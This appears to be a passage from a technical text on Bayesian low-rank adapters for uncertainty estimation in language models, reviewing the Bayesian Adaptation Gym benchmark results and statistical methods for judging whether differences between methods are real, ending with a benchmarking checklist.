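Yang and colleagues proposed Laplace-LoRA, which trains the adapter in the ordinary way and then fits a Gaussian around the trained values of A and B. The full covariance of 6 million parameters would have 3.6 × 10¹³ entries, so they approximate it with Kronecker factors. Even these are large, because each adapter matrix is very wide or very tall. The factors for A and those for B each have 4,096² + 8² entries, so together they hold 512 times as many numbers as the adapter. Yang and colleagues therefore compress the large factors with a truncated singular value decomposition, which keeps only their most important directions.

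Laplace-LoRA uses the linearised predictions described earlier. These need the derivative of every answer's logit with respect to every adapter weight, so prediction requires backpropagation. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, criticise the method for this and for its memory use. *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis* (2025) nevertheless applies it outside ordinary text, to predict which proteins interact.

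Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, instead learn the distribution during fine-tuning. BLoB applies Bayes by Backprop to A and leaves B as a point estimate:

W = W₀ + B(A_μ + A_σ ∘ ε)

Here A_μ and A_σ contain a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of A, ε is standard Gaussian noise, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Training maximises the ELBO using one sample per step. Because the noise passes through B, it can change the layer's output only along linear combinations of B's eight columns. The adapter adds no uncertainty in the other 4,088 directions of the 4,096-dimensional output.

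ScalaBL, the method of Samplawski and colleagues, makes far fewer numbers random. It places a vector s with r entries between the two matrices:

W = W₀ + B diag(s) A

Only s has a distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation for each entry. Sampling s can strengthen or weaken each of the eight learned components, but it can't change which inputs a component responds to.

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, TFB, that adds noise to a finished adapter BA. TFB starts from the singular value decomposition B = U diag(c) Vᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and c₁, …, c_r are their strengths, so BA = U diag(c) VᵀA. It adds noise with standard deviation σ_q/c_i to every entry in row i of VᵀA. Multiplying by diag(c) changes this standard deviation to σ_q, so the noise is equally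 large in every direction the adapter can reach. All layers share the same σ_q, which a binary search sets to the largest value that keeps the NLL on a chosen "anchor" dataset within a small tolerance of its original level.

| Method | Random numbers per layer | When the distribution is fitted | What determines its width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | 65,536 | After fine-tuning | Curvature of the log posterior |
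| BLoB | 32,768 | During fine-tuning | A learned standard deviation for each entry of A |
| ScalaBL | 8 | During fine-tuning | A learned standard deviation for each component |
| TFB | 32,768 | After fine-tuning | One noise level for the whole model |

The counts are for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer at rank 8. Newer methods also let the rank vary. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) randomly switches components of the adapter on and off, and *BaRA* (2026) makes the rank depend on the input.

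### How Bayesian Adaptation Gym tests them

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues presented *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* in August 2026 because these methods had no standard benchmark. It compares all four with ordinary fine-tuning, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of ten adapters. Four of its five authors also developed ScalaBL, which is worth remembering where that method does well.

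The text models are five versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and the vision-language models are three versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion. Each model has rank-8 adapters on two of the projections in every attention layer and on the output layer. Unless stated otherwise, fine-tuning takes 5,000 steps with four examples per step. The sampling methods average ten samples, and all results are means over four seeds. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original implementation instead of tuning them for the new models.

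*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* criticizes earlier papers mainly for their datasets, which were mostly multiple-choice questions on common sense and general knowledge. A recent model can answer many of these questions without fine-tuning. To quantify this, the benchmark measures headroom, the improvement from fine-tuning. The table shows the 8-billion-weight models before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

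| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 1,119 | 0.912 | 0.918 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
| Winogrande, small | Fill a gap with one of two words | 640 | 0.511 | 0.760 | 1.656 | 2.614 |
| Circuit Logic | Find the output of a logic circuit | 10,000 | 0.387 | 0.842 | 2.007 | 0.294 |
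| SLAKE | Yes–no questions about medical scans | 1,681 | 0.789 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.980 |
| MathVerse | Mathematics with diagrams | 1,465 | 0.502 | 0.513 | 1.749 | 4.757 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | Match a plot to one of four equations | 10,000 | 0.673 | 0.966 | 1.918 | 0.092 |

Fine-tuning raises accuracy on ARC-Challenge by only 0.006. The detailed results give 0.912 for the fine-tuned model, so there may be no gain. With so little to learn, all methods give much the same answers and differ mainly in their confidence. The test therefore measures recalibration, which temperature scaling already does with a single forward pass per prediction. BLoB lowered the NLL on ARC-Challenge from 0.833 to 0.258, and temperature scaling lowered it to 0.277, which is 97% of BLoB's improvement.

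The headroom on Circuit Logic is smaller than it appears. The pretrained model's accuracy of 0.387 is worse than guessing on a true–false task. In a later test on circuits, several fine-tuned models scored exactly 0.613, which is 1 − 0.387. Apparently 61.3% of the test circuits have the same answer, and the pretrained model always gave the other one. Always giving the more common answer would then score 0.613, and fine-tuning improved on that by 0.229, reaching 0.842.

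### Small training sets and repeated examples

The next table gives each method's NLL with the 8-billion-parameter models, including results for the large version of Winogrande, which has 10,234 training examples.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | Winogrande, small | Winogrande, large | SLAKE | MathVerse | SymbolicRegressionQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.833 | 2.614 | 0.362 | 0.980 | 4.757 | 0.092 |
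| Temperature scaling | 0.277 | 0.583 | 0.369 | 0.270 | 1.136 | 0.090 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.839 | 2.373 | 0.359 | 1.061 | 4.265 | 0.103 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.640 | 1.803 | 0.358 | 0.716 | 1.849 | 0.132 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.853 | 0.605 | 0.338 | 0.320 | 1.107 | 0.093 |
| BLoB | 0.258 | 0.613 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 1.218 | 0.102 |
| ScalaBL | 0.264 | 0.648 | 0.390 | 0.265 | 1.072 | 0.141 |
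| TFB | 0.578 | 1.867 | 0.361 | 0.582 | 3.180 | 0.091 |

With about 10,000 training examples, the point estimate did as well as most Bayesian methods, even on SymbolicRegressionQA, where fine-tuning could improve the model a lot. Room for improvement alone therefore does not give Bayesian methods an advantage. Bayesian methods did much better than the point estimate only on the smaller datasets. Samplawski and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the four sizes of Winogrande they tested, where the differences between methods shrank as the training set grew.

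The fixed number of steps exaggerates this effect. Fine-tuning always processes 20,000 examples, so it repeats the 160 examples of the smallest Winogrande set 125 times, the 640 of the small set about 31 times and the 10,234 of the large set only about twice. This repetition causes some of the point estimate's overconfidence on the smallest set, where its NLL was 3.030, far worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by giving both answers a probability of 0.5.

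Stopping earlier might therefore be a strong baseline. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge and found that its ECE was lowest early in training. Further training increased the ECE and hardly improved accuracy. But early stopping may not remove the whole advantage of Bayesian methods. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which introduces another adapter method, applies early stopping based on NLL to every method it compares. It still reports an 84% lower ECE for its own method than for a point estimate on the small Winogrande set.

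Temperature scaling had the best NLL on the small Winogrande set, but Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30,164 extra labelled questions, 47 times as many as they used for fine-tuning. Someone who had these labels would use most of them for training. The size of the validation set was probably not decisive, though, because temperature scaling still matched BLoB and ScalaBL on SLAKE with only 355 validation questions.

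BLoB can improve a model's answers as well as its confidence in them, whereas temperature scaling changes only the confidence. On the smallest Winogrande set, BLoB raised accuracy from 0.717 to 0.739 and had a better Brier score than temperature scaling (0.390 against 0.413). Its NLL was worse (0.722 against 0.636), which suggests it still made some very confident mistakes. Fitting a temperature to BLoB's averaged predictions might have reduced the confidence of those mistakes.

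The small models show again how misleading ECE can be. With a model of 0.6 billion weights, BLoB had the lowest ECE of all methods on the small Winogrande set, 0.016. But its accuracy was 0.501 and its NLL 0.694, about what it would have scored by always giving both answers a probability of 0.5. The point estimate had an ECE of 0.401, but its accuracy of 0.574 was better than chance.

Laplace-LoRA could be badly underconfident. Its ECE on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.057 with the smallest model to 0.457 with the largest, which answered 90% of the questions correctly. A model with that accuracy can be overconfident by at most 10 percentage points, so most of the error must be underconfidence. The curvature estimate is a likely cause. A training example whose answer has probability p adds curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), which is about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. If an overfitted adapter is that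 confident about most of its training examples, the data barely narrow the Gaussian posterior, and its width depends almost entirely on the prior variance. Tuning that variance for each model might have avoided the problem.

TFB probably had the opposite problem. Samplawski and colleagues used the training set as the anchor and allowed its NLL to change by 0.3%. If an overfitted adapter has a training NLL of 0.01, that NLL can rise by only 0.00003, so TFB can add almost no noise. Using a held-out anchor dataset would test the method more fairly.

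The adapter ensembles improved NLL more than the text ensembles did in the WILDS tests, although the members of both shared a pretrained model. On the small Winogrande set, an ensemble of ten adapters lowered the NLL of the 8-billion-weight model from 2.614 to 1.803 without improving accuracy. For the 14-billion-weight model, NLL fell from 2.070 to 0.951. Temperature scaling reached 0.531 on the larger model, so the ensemble's combined predictions were still overconfident.

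### Prediction time and memory

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* measures latency and peak memory for all five text models on batches of four Winogrande questions. The point estimate and temperature scaling each need one forward pass and were much faster than the methods that average ten samples. None of the sampling methods was clearly faster than the others. ScalaBL draws eight random numbers per layer and BLoB draws tens of thousands, but both run the whole network for every sample.

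Peak memory was nearly the same for all methods except Laplace-LoRA, because the samples run one after another and share the frozen weights. Laplace-LoRA, whose fast-growing memory use is discussed in the section on costs, was also slower than the point estimate, even though it doesn't run the network once per sample. At least some of the extra time comes from backpropagation at prediction time.

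Fine-tuning typically took 5 to 20 minutes per run on one processor, so training an ensemble of ten adapters one after another would take about 50 to 200 minutes, which is practical for many users. For a model that answers many questions, the tenfold increase in computation at prediction time will matter more.

### Noisy medical images and other shifts

To test robustness, Samplawski and colleagues added random noise to the SLAKE scans after fine-tuning. They doubled the standard deviation of the noise in steps from 1 to 128, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They evaluated each of the four trained versions ten times, because the noise differs from run to run.

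Accuracy fell and NLL rose for every method as the noise increased. At the highest noise level, the point estimate still had low average entropy on its wrong answers. BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA had much higher entropy on theirs, but temperature scaling was again competitive. High entropy on wrong answers is useful only if entropy is lower on correct ones. This measure leaves out correct answers, so a model with high entropy on every noisy scan would also do well. The AUROC for detecting errors would include both correct and wrong answers.

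Another test fine-tuned the models on the elementary science questions of OpenBookQA and then evaluated them on five MMLU subjects. For models with 8 billion weights, temperature scaling had a lower NLL than all four Bayesian adapter methods on computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics. BLoB (0.336) and ScalaBL (0.304) did better than temperature scaling (0.387) only on biology. In the image results of Ovadia and colleagues, by contrast, temperature scaling fell behind as the shift grew. The difference may be because the answers to such questions depend mainly on knowledge in the frozen weights, so the sampled adapters disagree too little when that knowledge is missing.

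Circuit Logic allows a more controlled shift, because the same problem can appear as a drawn circuit or as a formula. The Bayesian methods had no consistent advantage when the test used the format not seen in fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on circuits, the 4-billion-weight model solved 80.3% of the formulas with BLoB and 66.0% with the point estimate. The 1.7-billion-weight model solved 66.4% with BLoB and 78.4% with the point estimate.

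### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning gives the clearest support for Bayesian adapters in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. The test uses SymbolicRegressionQA and the 8-billion-weight vision-language model. It treats the 10,000 training questions as unlabelled and starts by labelling ten random ones. Each round then has four steps:

1. Train a new adapter from scratch for 1,000 steps on all examples labelled so far.
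2. Draw 1,000 random questions from the unlabelled ones.
3. Compute an acquisition score for each, which estimates how much its label would teach the model.
4. Label the ten questions with the highest scores and add them to the training set.

The Bayesian methods use Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) as the acquisition score. BALD is the knowledge uncertainty from the first section, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the samples' predictions. The point estimate and temperature scaling use total entropy instead.

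Ranking by entropy and ranking by BALD can select different questions. If all ten samples give each of the four equations a probability of 0.25 for one plot, its entropy is 1.386, the maximum, but its BALD score is zero. For a second plot, suppose five samples give the first equation 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, while the other five give 0.97 to the second equation. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.791 and each sample has an entropy of 0.168, so the BALD score is 0.623. Ranking by entropy would select the first plot, while ranking by BALD would select the second, where a label would show which half of the samples is wrong. Scoring 1,000 candidates with ten samples takes 10,000 forward passes per round, compared with 1,000 for a point estimate, so BALD makes sense when labels are expensive.

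All Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a better NLL than the point estimate in this test. ScalaBL did best, followed by the ensemble and TFB. BLoB was only about as good as Monte Carlo dropout, although it had been far ahead of dropout on the small question-answering datasets. Samplawski and colleagues suggest that ScalaBL benefits from having so few random numbers, which limits overfitting, and that Laplace-LoRA estimates the curvature poorly from so few examples.

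The best methods in the new ranking may have done well because they cope with small training sets, rather than because they chose better questions. Such methods would also have a better NLL if the questions were chosen at random. Overfitting is severe in the first round, which repeats ten examples 400 times. Training every method on the same random questions would separate the two effects and could remove much of the apparent benefit, as it did for the deep ensemble that Hofman and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.

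### What adapter samples leave out

An adapter posterior describes uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning. Every sample uses the same frozen weights W₀, so all samples share any error from pretraining that fine-tuning did not correct. As with last-layer Laplace, they also all miss any input detail that the frozen layers discard.

Nearly all the results come from one family of models, but Samplawski and colleagues repeated some tests with the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and found a similar pattern. On the small Winogrande set, its NLL was 4.182 with the point estimate, 0.636 with BLoB and 0.633 with ScalaBL. Changing the rank between 4 and 32 had little effect on the comparison.

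Model size seems to matter more. On ARC-Challenge, as the model grew from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, ECE fell from 0.363 to 0.057 for the point estimate but only from 0.045 to 0.034 for BLoB. If this trend continues, Bayesian adapters will do little to improve the calibration of much larger models on questions those models already answer well. They could still help with specialised tasks that have few examples.

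The benchmark also tests only questions with a fixed list of short answers, using the model's probabilities for the options as class probabilities. In free text, a correct answer can be worded in many ways, so a low probability for one sentence does not imply uncertainty about its meaning.

Other methods estimate uncertainty from generated answers and do not need a distribution over weights. Self-consistency samples several answers from the same model and measures how often they agree, while verbalised confidence uses the model's own statement of how sure it is. LM-Polygraph, a 2025 benchmark of uncertainty methods for language models by Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, does not include Bayesian methods, according to Samplawski and colleagues. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* leaves out self-consistency and verbalised confidence, so neither benchmark shows which approach is better.

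Self-consistency measures agreement among repeated answers from one model, whereas adapter sampling measures agreement among models with different adapter weights. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, it will repeat that answer in about 99 of 100 attempts, so self-consistency will indicate high confidence. Ten sampled adapters could reveal the error if some of them favour another answer. Self-consistency, however, also works for commercial models whose weights are not public. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of forward passes, for example ten answers from one model and one answer from each of ten adapters.

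Some work from 2026 goes beyond multiple choice. *Bayesian-LoRA* also tests next-token prediction on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With N = 2, its ECE on the 5% most uncertain tokens was 1.26%, compared with 1.60% for the point estimate. This gain is modest, and next-token prediction is easier to score than a newly written answer, because the article supplies both the preceding words and the correct next one. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many positions over several steps instead of strictly from left to right. The method works on a fixed pretrained model without training adapters, so it could provide uncertainty estimates even when a user has no examples for fine-tuning.

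## Deciding whether a difference between methods is real

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* reports an NLL on ARC-Challenge of 0.258 for BLoB and 0.264 for ScalaBL, each averaged over four seeds. Benchmark tables contain many gaps of this size. Whether such a gap would reappear depends on how much the scores change when someone repeats the experiment, and on which parts they repeat.

### Five sources of variation

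| Source | What changes | Does a new seed change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample | The examples available for training | No |
| Random start | Initial weights, order of the batches, random augmentation | Yes |
| Tuning | The settings that the search finds | Only if the search runs again |
| Test sample | The examples used for scoring | No |
| Posterior sampling | The weights drawn for prediction | Yes, if the seed also controls prediction |

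Training with several seeds, the usual practice, therefore covers variation from random initialization and posterior sampling. But someone who repeats the comparison on their own data will also have different training and test examples, and probably different settings.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured most of these sources on five tasks, including CIFAR-10 and two text tasks. They changed one source at a time and trained 200 networks for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance, usually more than twice as much as changing the initial weights. They also repeated the search for settings 20 times, with up to 200 trials each, and this caused about as much variance on average as changing the initial weights.

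The size of the test set explained most of the variation from resampling. If a classifier has accuracy a on n independent test examples, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/n). At 92% accuracy, this is 0.86 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 0.27 for 10,000. Running more seeds does not reduce this standard deviation, because every run uses the same test set.

Comparing two methods example by example removes some of this noise. Suppose one method classifies 9,300 of 10,000 images correctly and another 9,240. If the methods were tested on separate sets of images, the gap of 60 would be only 1.6 standard deviations. If they share a test set, the gap depends only on the images that exactly one method classifies correctly. If the first method alone is right on 230 images and the second alone on 170, the standard deviation of the gap is about √400 = 20 images, so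 the gap is three standard deviations.

Most researchers tune once and reuse the settings for every run. Those runs share any luck in the search, so their scores are correlated. If V is the variance of one run's score and ρ the average correlation between runs, the average of k runs has variance

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

As k grows, this approaches ρV instead of zero. With ρ = 0.5, even 1,000 runs give no more precision than two independent ones. In the experiments of Bouthillier and colleagues, varying only the initial weights gave at most the precision of about two fully independent repeats, however many runs they averaged. Varying everything except the tuning gave the precision of between two and 100 independent repeats, depending on the task. 100 runs took 21 hours this way, compared with 1,070 hours when they also repeated the tuning for each run.

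### How far one run can be from the average

Two studies from 2026 measured the variation for Bayesian methods. Both trained small regression networks 50 times at each training-set size, using a new training sample and random start each time but keeping the test set and settings the same. The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better.

The first, *A Tale of Two Variances* by Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), examined how well a single run represents the average of all 50. On Seoul Bike, a dataset about demand for shared bicycles, the worst case was a point estimate trained on 100 examples. Its score was within 10% of the average in only 5.9% of runs, or about three of the 50. The lowest share for Monte Carlo dropout on the same dataset was 65.8%.

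Zhan and colleagues also report a typical error of 93.6% for the point estimate in this case, which conflicts with their full results. They define this error as the standard deviation divided by the mean, and their listed values of 0.48 and 0.95 give 51%. The 5.9% may have the same problem. Even with a standard deviation of half the mean, most single runs would still fall outside the 10% range.

More training data did not always make the scores more stable. On Kin8nm, a dataset about a robot arm, the point estimate had a mean CRPS of 0.62 (standard deviation 0.11) with 100 examples, 0.83 (0.34) with 500 and 0.27 (0.01) with 1,000. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the training loss caused this instability. The network predicts both a mean μ and a variance σ² for each outcome y, and the slope of the Gaussian NLL with respect to μ is −(y − μ)/σ². If a prediction is off by 2, the slope's size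 is 2 when σ is 1 but only 0.02 when σ is 10. A network that responds to early errors by raising its variance therefore almost stops correcting its mean.

A modified loss that weakens this effect made the variance fall steadily with more data, but longer training and picking the best of ten starts did not. Deep ensembles had similar peaks, but dropout had none. The paper's explanation for why dropout should be immune is inconsistent, because the main text says dropout has no separate variance output and the appendix says every method has one. No method had such peaks in four classification tasks scored with the Brier score, so the worst figures may apply only to regression with learned variances.

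### Rankings that reverse with the training set

The second study, *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* by Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), compared six methods on five datasets with 30 to 500 training examples. To separate real differences from noise, it uses a hierarchical model of the scores:

y_{m,i} ~ N(μ_m + γ_i, σ_m²)

γ_i ~ N(0, σ_γ²)

μ_m ~ N(μ₀, τ²)

Here y_{m,i} is the score of method m in repeat i, and μ_m is the method's long-run average. In each repeat, all methods train on the same sample, and γ_i represents how favourable that sample is. The remaining spread σ_m can differ between methods. The last line pulls the estimated averages slightly towards each other, which matters mainly when there are few repeats.

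Fitting the model gives a posterior over the average scores, not over a network's weights. The probability that dropout is better than a deep ensemble on that dataset at that training size is the share of this posterior in which dropout has the lower average CRPS.

| Training examples | Kin8nm | Yacht | Synthetic | Energy | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
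| 50 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | – | 0.95 |

Dropout was almost certainly better than the ensemble on Kin8nm, but almost certainly worse on Yacht with 50 or more examples. On the synthetic data and on Energy, the order reversed as the training set grew. Testing on only one of these datasets, or at only one training size, could have made either method look better.

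However, the ensemble's lead was small where the order reversed. On Energy with 200 examples, the mean score was 0.095 for dropout (standard deviation 0.010) and 0.090 for the ensemble (standard deviation 0.012). If each method were run once more, the ensemble would be ahead only about 63% of the time, and the same is true of the synthetic data with 30 examples.

The fixed settings may also explain part of the ranking. Every ensemble member trained for 500 epochs regardless of the number of examples. With 50 synthetic examples, the ensemble's 90% intervals contained only 58% of the outcomes, compared with 69% for dropout. Shorter training might have helped the ensemble more than it would have helped dropout.

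### The minimum detectable difference

A high probability that one method is better on average does not mean that a new experiment would show it. Zhan and colleagues therefore also calculate a minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap for which one new run of each method would give the right order with 80% probability:

MDD = 0.84 · √(Var(μ_A − μ_B) + σ_A² + σ_B²)

The variance under the root measures the remaining uncertainty about the two averages, and 0.84 is the 80th percentile of a standard Gaussian. The paper's appendix gives 1.28, the 90th percentile, but the published results fit 0.84.

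With 50 synthetic examples, dropout had a mean CRPS of 0.192 (standard deviation 0.015) and the ensemble had 0.206 (standard deviation 0.017), a gap of 0.014. For a single run of each method, the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.015² + 0.017²) = 0.0227. Averaging 50 runs divides this by √50, giving 0.0032. The gap is more than four times this standard deviation, so the posterior probability that dropout is better rounds to 1.000.

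For one new run of each method, the relevant value is the full 0.0227. Multiplying it by 0.84 gives a minimum detectable difference of about 0.019, which is larger than the gap. A new pair of runs would favour dropout only 73% of the time. This calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the means, which adds little after 50 repeats. Zhan and colleagues fit the full model and report a gap of 0.015, a minimum detectable difference of 0.021 and a probability of 72%.

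With the same values, two runs per method would give the right order at least 80% of the time, and eight would give it 95% of the time. A conventional significance test at the 5% level would need about 21 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. These numbers assume independent runs. If both methods train on the same samples and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold for one pair falls from 0.019 to just under 0.014.

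These networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, or about 5,000 weights with eight inputs. The spread of their scores is a poor guide to the spread for a pretrained model with billions of weights. That model's scores could vary less because all runs share most of their weights, or more if the fine-tuning set is tiny. The same calculation applies to larger models, but the standard deviations have to be measured on the models being compared.

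Bouthillier and colleagues propose a simpler rule, which pairs the runs of two methods and calculates the share of pairs the first one wins. They call that method better if a confidence interval for this share lies entirely above 0.5 and reaches above 0.75. With 40 wins in 50 pairs, the 95% interval is about 0.68 to 0.90, which passes. Four wins in five pairs give the same share, but the interval starts at 0.4, so the comparison is undecided. In their simulations, this rule missed about 30% of the improvements worth detecting, while comparing single runs missed about 75%. It also gave false alarms about 5% of the time instead of 10%.

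### Unequal tuning

Repeating an experiment cannot correct a comparison in which one method was tuned better. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found such a case in the UCI regression benchmarks. The original protocol trained every network for 40 epochs. Later papers trained new methods to convergence but compared them, directly or through other papers' results, with baselines from the 40-epoch protocol. The table gives the root mean squared error after Mukhoti and colleagues retrained dropout. VMG and PBP-MV are two of the methods that earlier papers had reported as better than dropout.

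| Dataset | Dropout, 40 epochs | Dropout, 4,000 epochs | Dropout, 4,000 epochs and grid search | VMG | PBP-MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.66 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Yacht | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Concrete | 5.23 | 4.93 | 4.82 | 4.89 | 5.08 |

On the Energy dataset, VMG had appeared three times as accurate as dropout, but training dropout properly removed the whole difference. Mukhoti and colleagues reran only dropout, which one of them, Gal, had helped introduce as a Bayesian method. They copied the other scores from earlier papers, so their results undermine the earlier claims without proving that dropout is the best method. Copying scores remained common. For example, *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) uses the 4,000-epoch results for dropout, but trains its own networks for 2,000 epochs and takes the deep ensemble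 scores from the original deep ensembles paper.

The problem also arises outside Bayesian methods. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms that learn to act from recorded data. Thorough tuning changed the algorithms' ranking as well as their scores.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines fair tuning as giving every method a comparable opportunity to perform well. An equal number of trials does not guarantee this. Suppose a fifth of each setting's range works well and the search picks values at random. In 20 trials, a method with one setting has a 99% chance of finding a good value, but a method with three settings has only a 15% chance of finding a good combination. Equal compute instead favours methods with short runs. Plotting the score against tuning compute avoids having to choose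 one budget.

The time budget also has to be enforced equally for every method. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) re-examines a comparison in which two systems treated the budget as a hard limit, while the third checked it only between steps of a loop and so had more time. The comparison produced extremely small p-values, but p-values account only for random variation, so they could not expose the unequal time.

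Choosing settings by their test scores adds another bias. If 100 settings are equally good and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.010, the best score is expected to be about 0.025 better than average by luck, or 0.015 with ten settings. Choosing settings on validation data avoids this bias in the test score.

### How weights decide the winner of a composite score

A composite score combines several properties into one number. URSABench, for example, averages AUROCs with equal weights. The next table compares three invented methods under three sets of weights. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

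| Method | Accuracy | Error detection | OOD detection | Equal weights | Half on accuracy | Half on OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.820 | **0.850** | 0.795 |
| H | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.75 | **0.837** | 0.843 | 0.815 |
| J | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.833 | 0.835 | **0.840** |

Each method ranks first once, although the measurements are the same. More repeats would not show which method is better, because the disagreement is about which property matters most.

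Rescaling can also change which method wins. Some benchmarks rescale each column so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. With equal weights, H then leads with 0.47, and G and J have 0.33 each. Adding a fourth method with an accuracy of 0.84, error detection of 0.50 and OOD detection of 0.72 raises G and J to 0.58 but leaves H at 0.47, behind both. The new method is no better than the others in any column, but its low error detection score widens the range of that column, which shrinks H's lead there after rescaling.

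An average over datasets also gives some kinds of data more weight than others, since a kind represented by three similar datasets counts three times. Omi and colleagues found that different subsets of their 114 datasets, each about the size of an established benchmark, produced conflicting rankings.

A composite is more informative if the report states which weights favour which method. If the two columns other than accuracy are weighted equally, J ranks first when accuracy has less than 20% of the total weight, H ranks first between 20% and about 45%, and G ranks first above that. Readers who know what they need can then choose a method without relying on the designer's preferences.

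### A checklist for running or reviewing a benchmark

1. Name the intended use, the main score and any composite weights before the first run. Use a proper scoring rule as the main score, and report accuracy and calibration beside it.
2. Include a well-tuned point estimate, the same network with temperature scaling, and a deep ensemble whose number of members is stated.
3. Run every baseline again under the same conditions, with the same data, architecture, augmentation and treatment of batch normalisation. Do not copy scores from other papers.
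4. List each method's search ranges, number of trials and actual compute. Choose settings and temperatures on data that play no part in the final scores.
5. Vary the training sample, the data split and the seeds together, and repeat the tuning if the budget allows. State which sources stayed fixed.
6. Estimate the spread from a few pilot runs, then calculate how many repeats the smallest interesting gap requires.
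7. Compare methods on the same splits and test examples. Report the difference with an interval, and mark every method that the data cannot separate from the best.
8. Count failed runs. With 30 synthetic examples, only 58% of SWAG runs converged in the study by Zhan and colleagues, and its reported scores omit the rest.
9. Double the number of posterior samples and check that the scores hardly change.
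10. Report shifted data, near and far OOD data and adversarial inputs separately. Attack the averaged prediction, and keep the OOD test sets out of training and tuning.
11. Measure training time, prediction time and peak memory on named hardware, and add the compute spent on tuning.
12. Use several datasets and correct for the number of comparisons. Even five wins on five datasets give a two-sided sign test a p-value of only 0.06.
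13. Include a regression task if the claim covers regression, where Farquhar warns that a model can be wrong by far more than in classification. Restrict the conclusions to the model sizes and amounts of data tested.
14. Publish the code, the software versions and each run's prediction for every test example, so that others can apply different scores, weights and costs.
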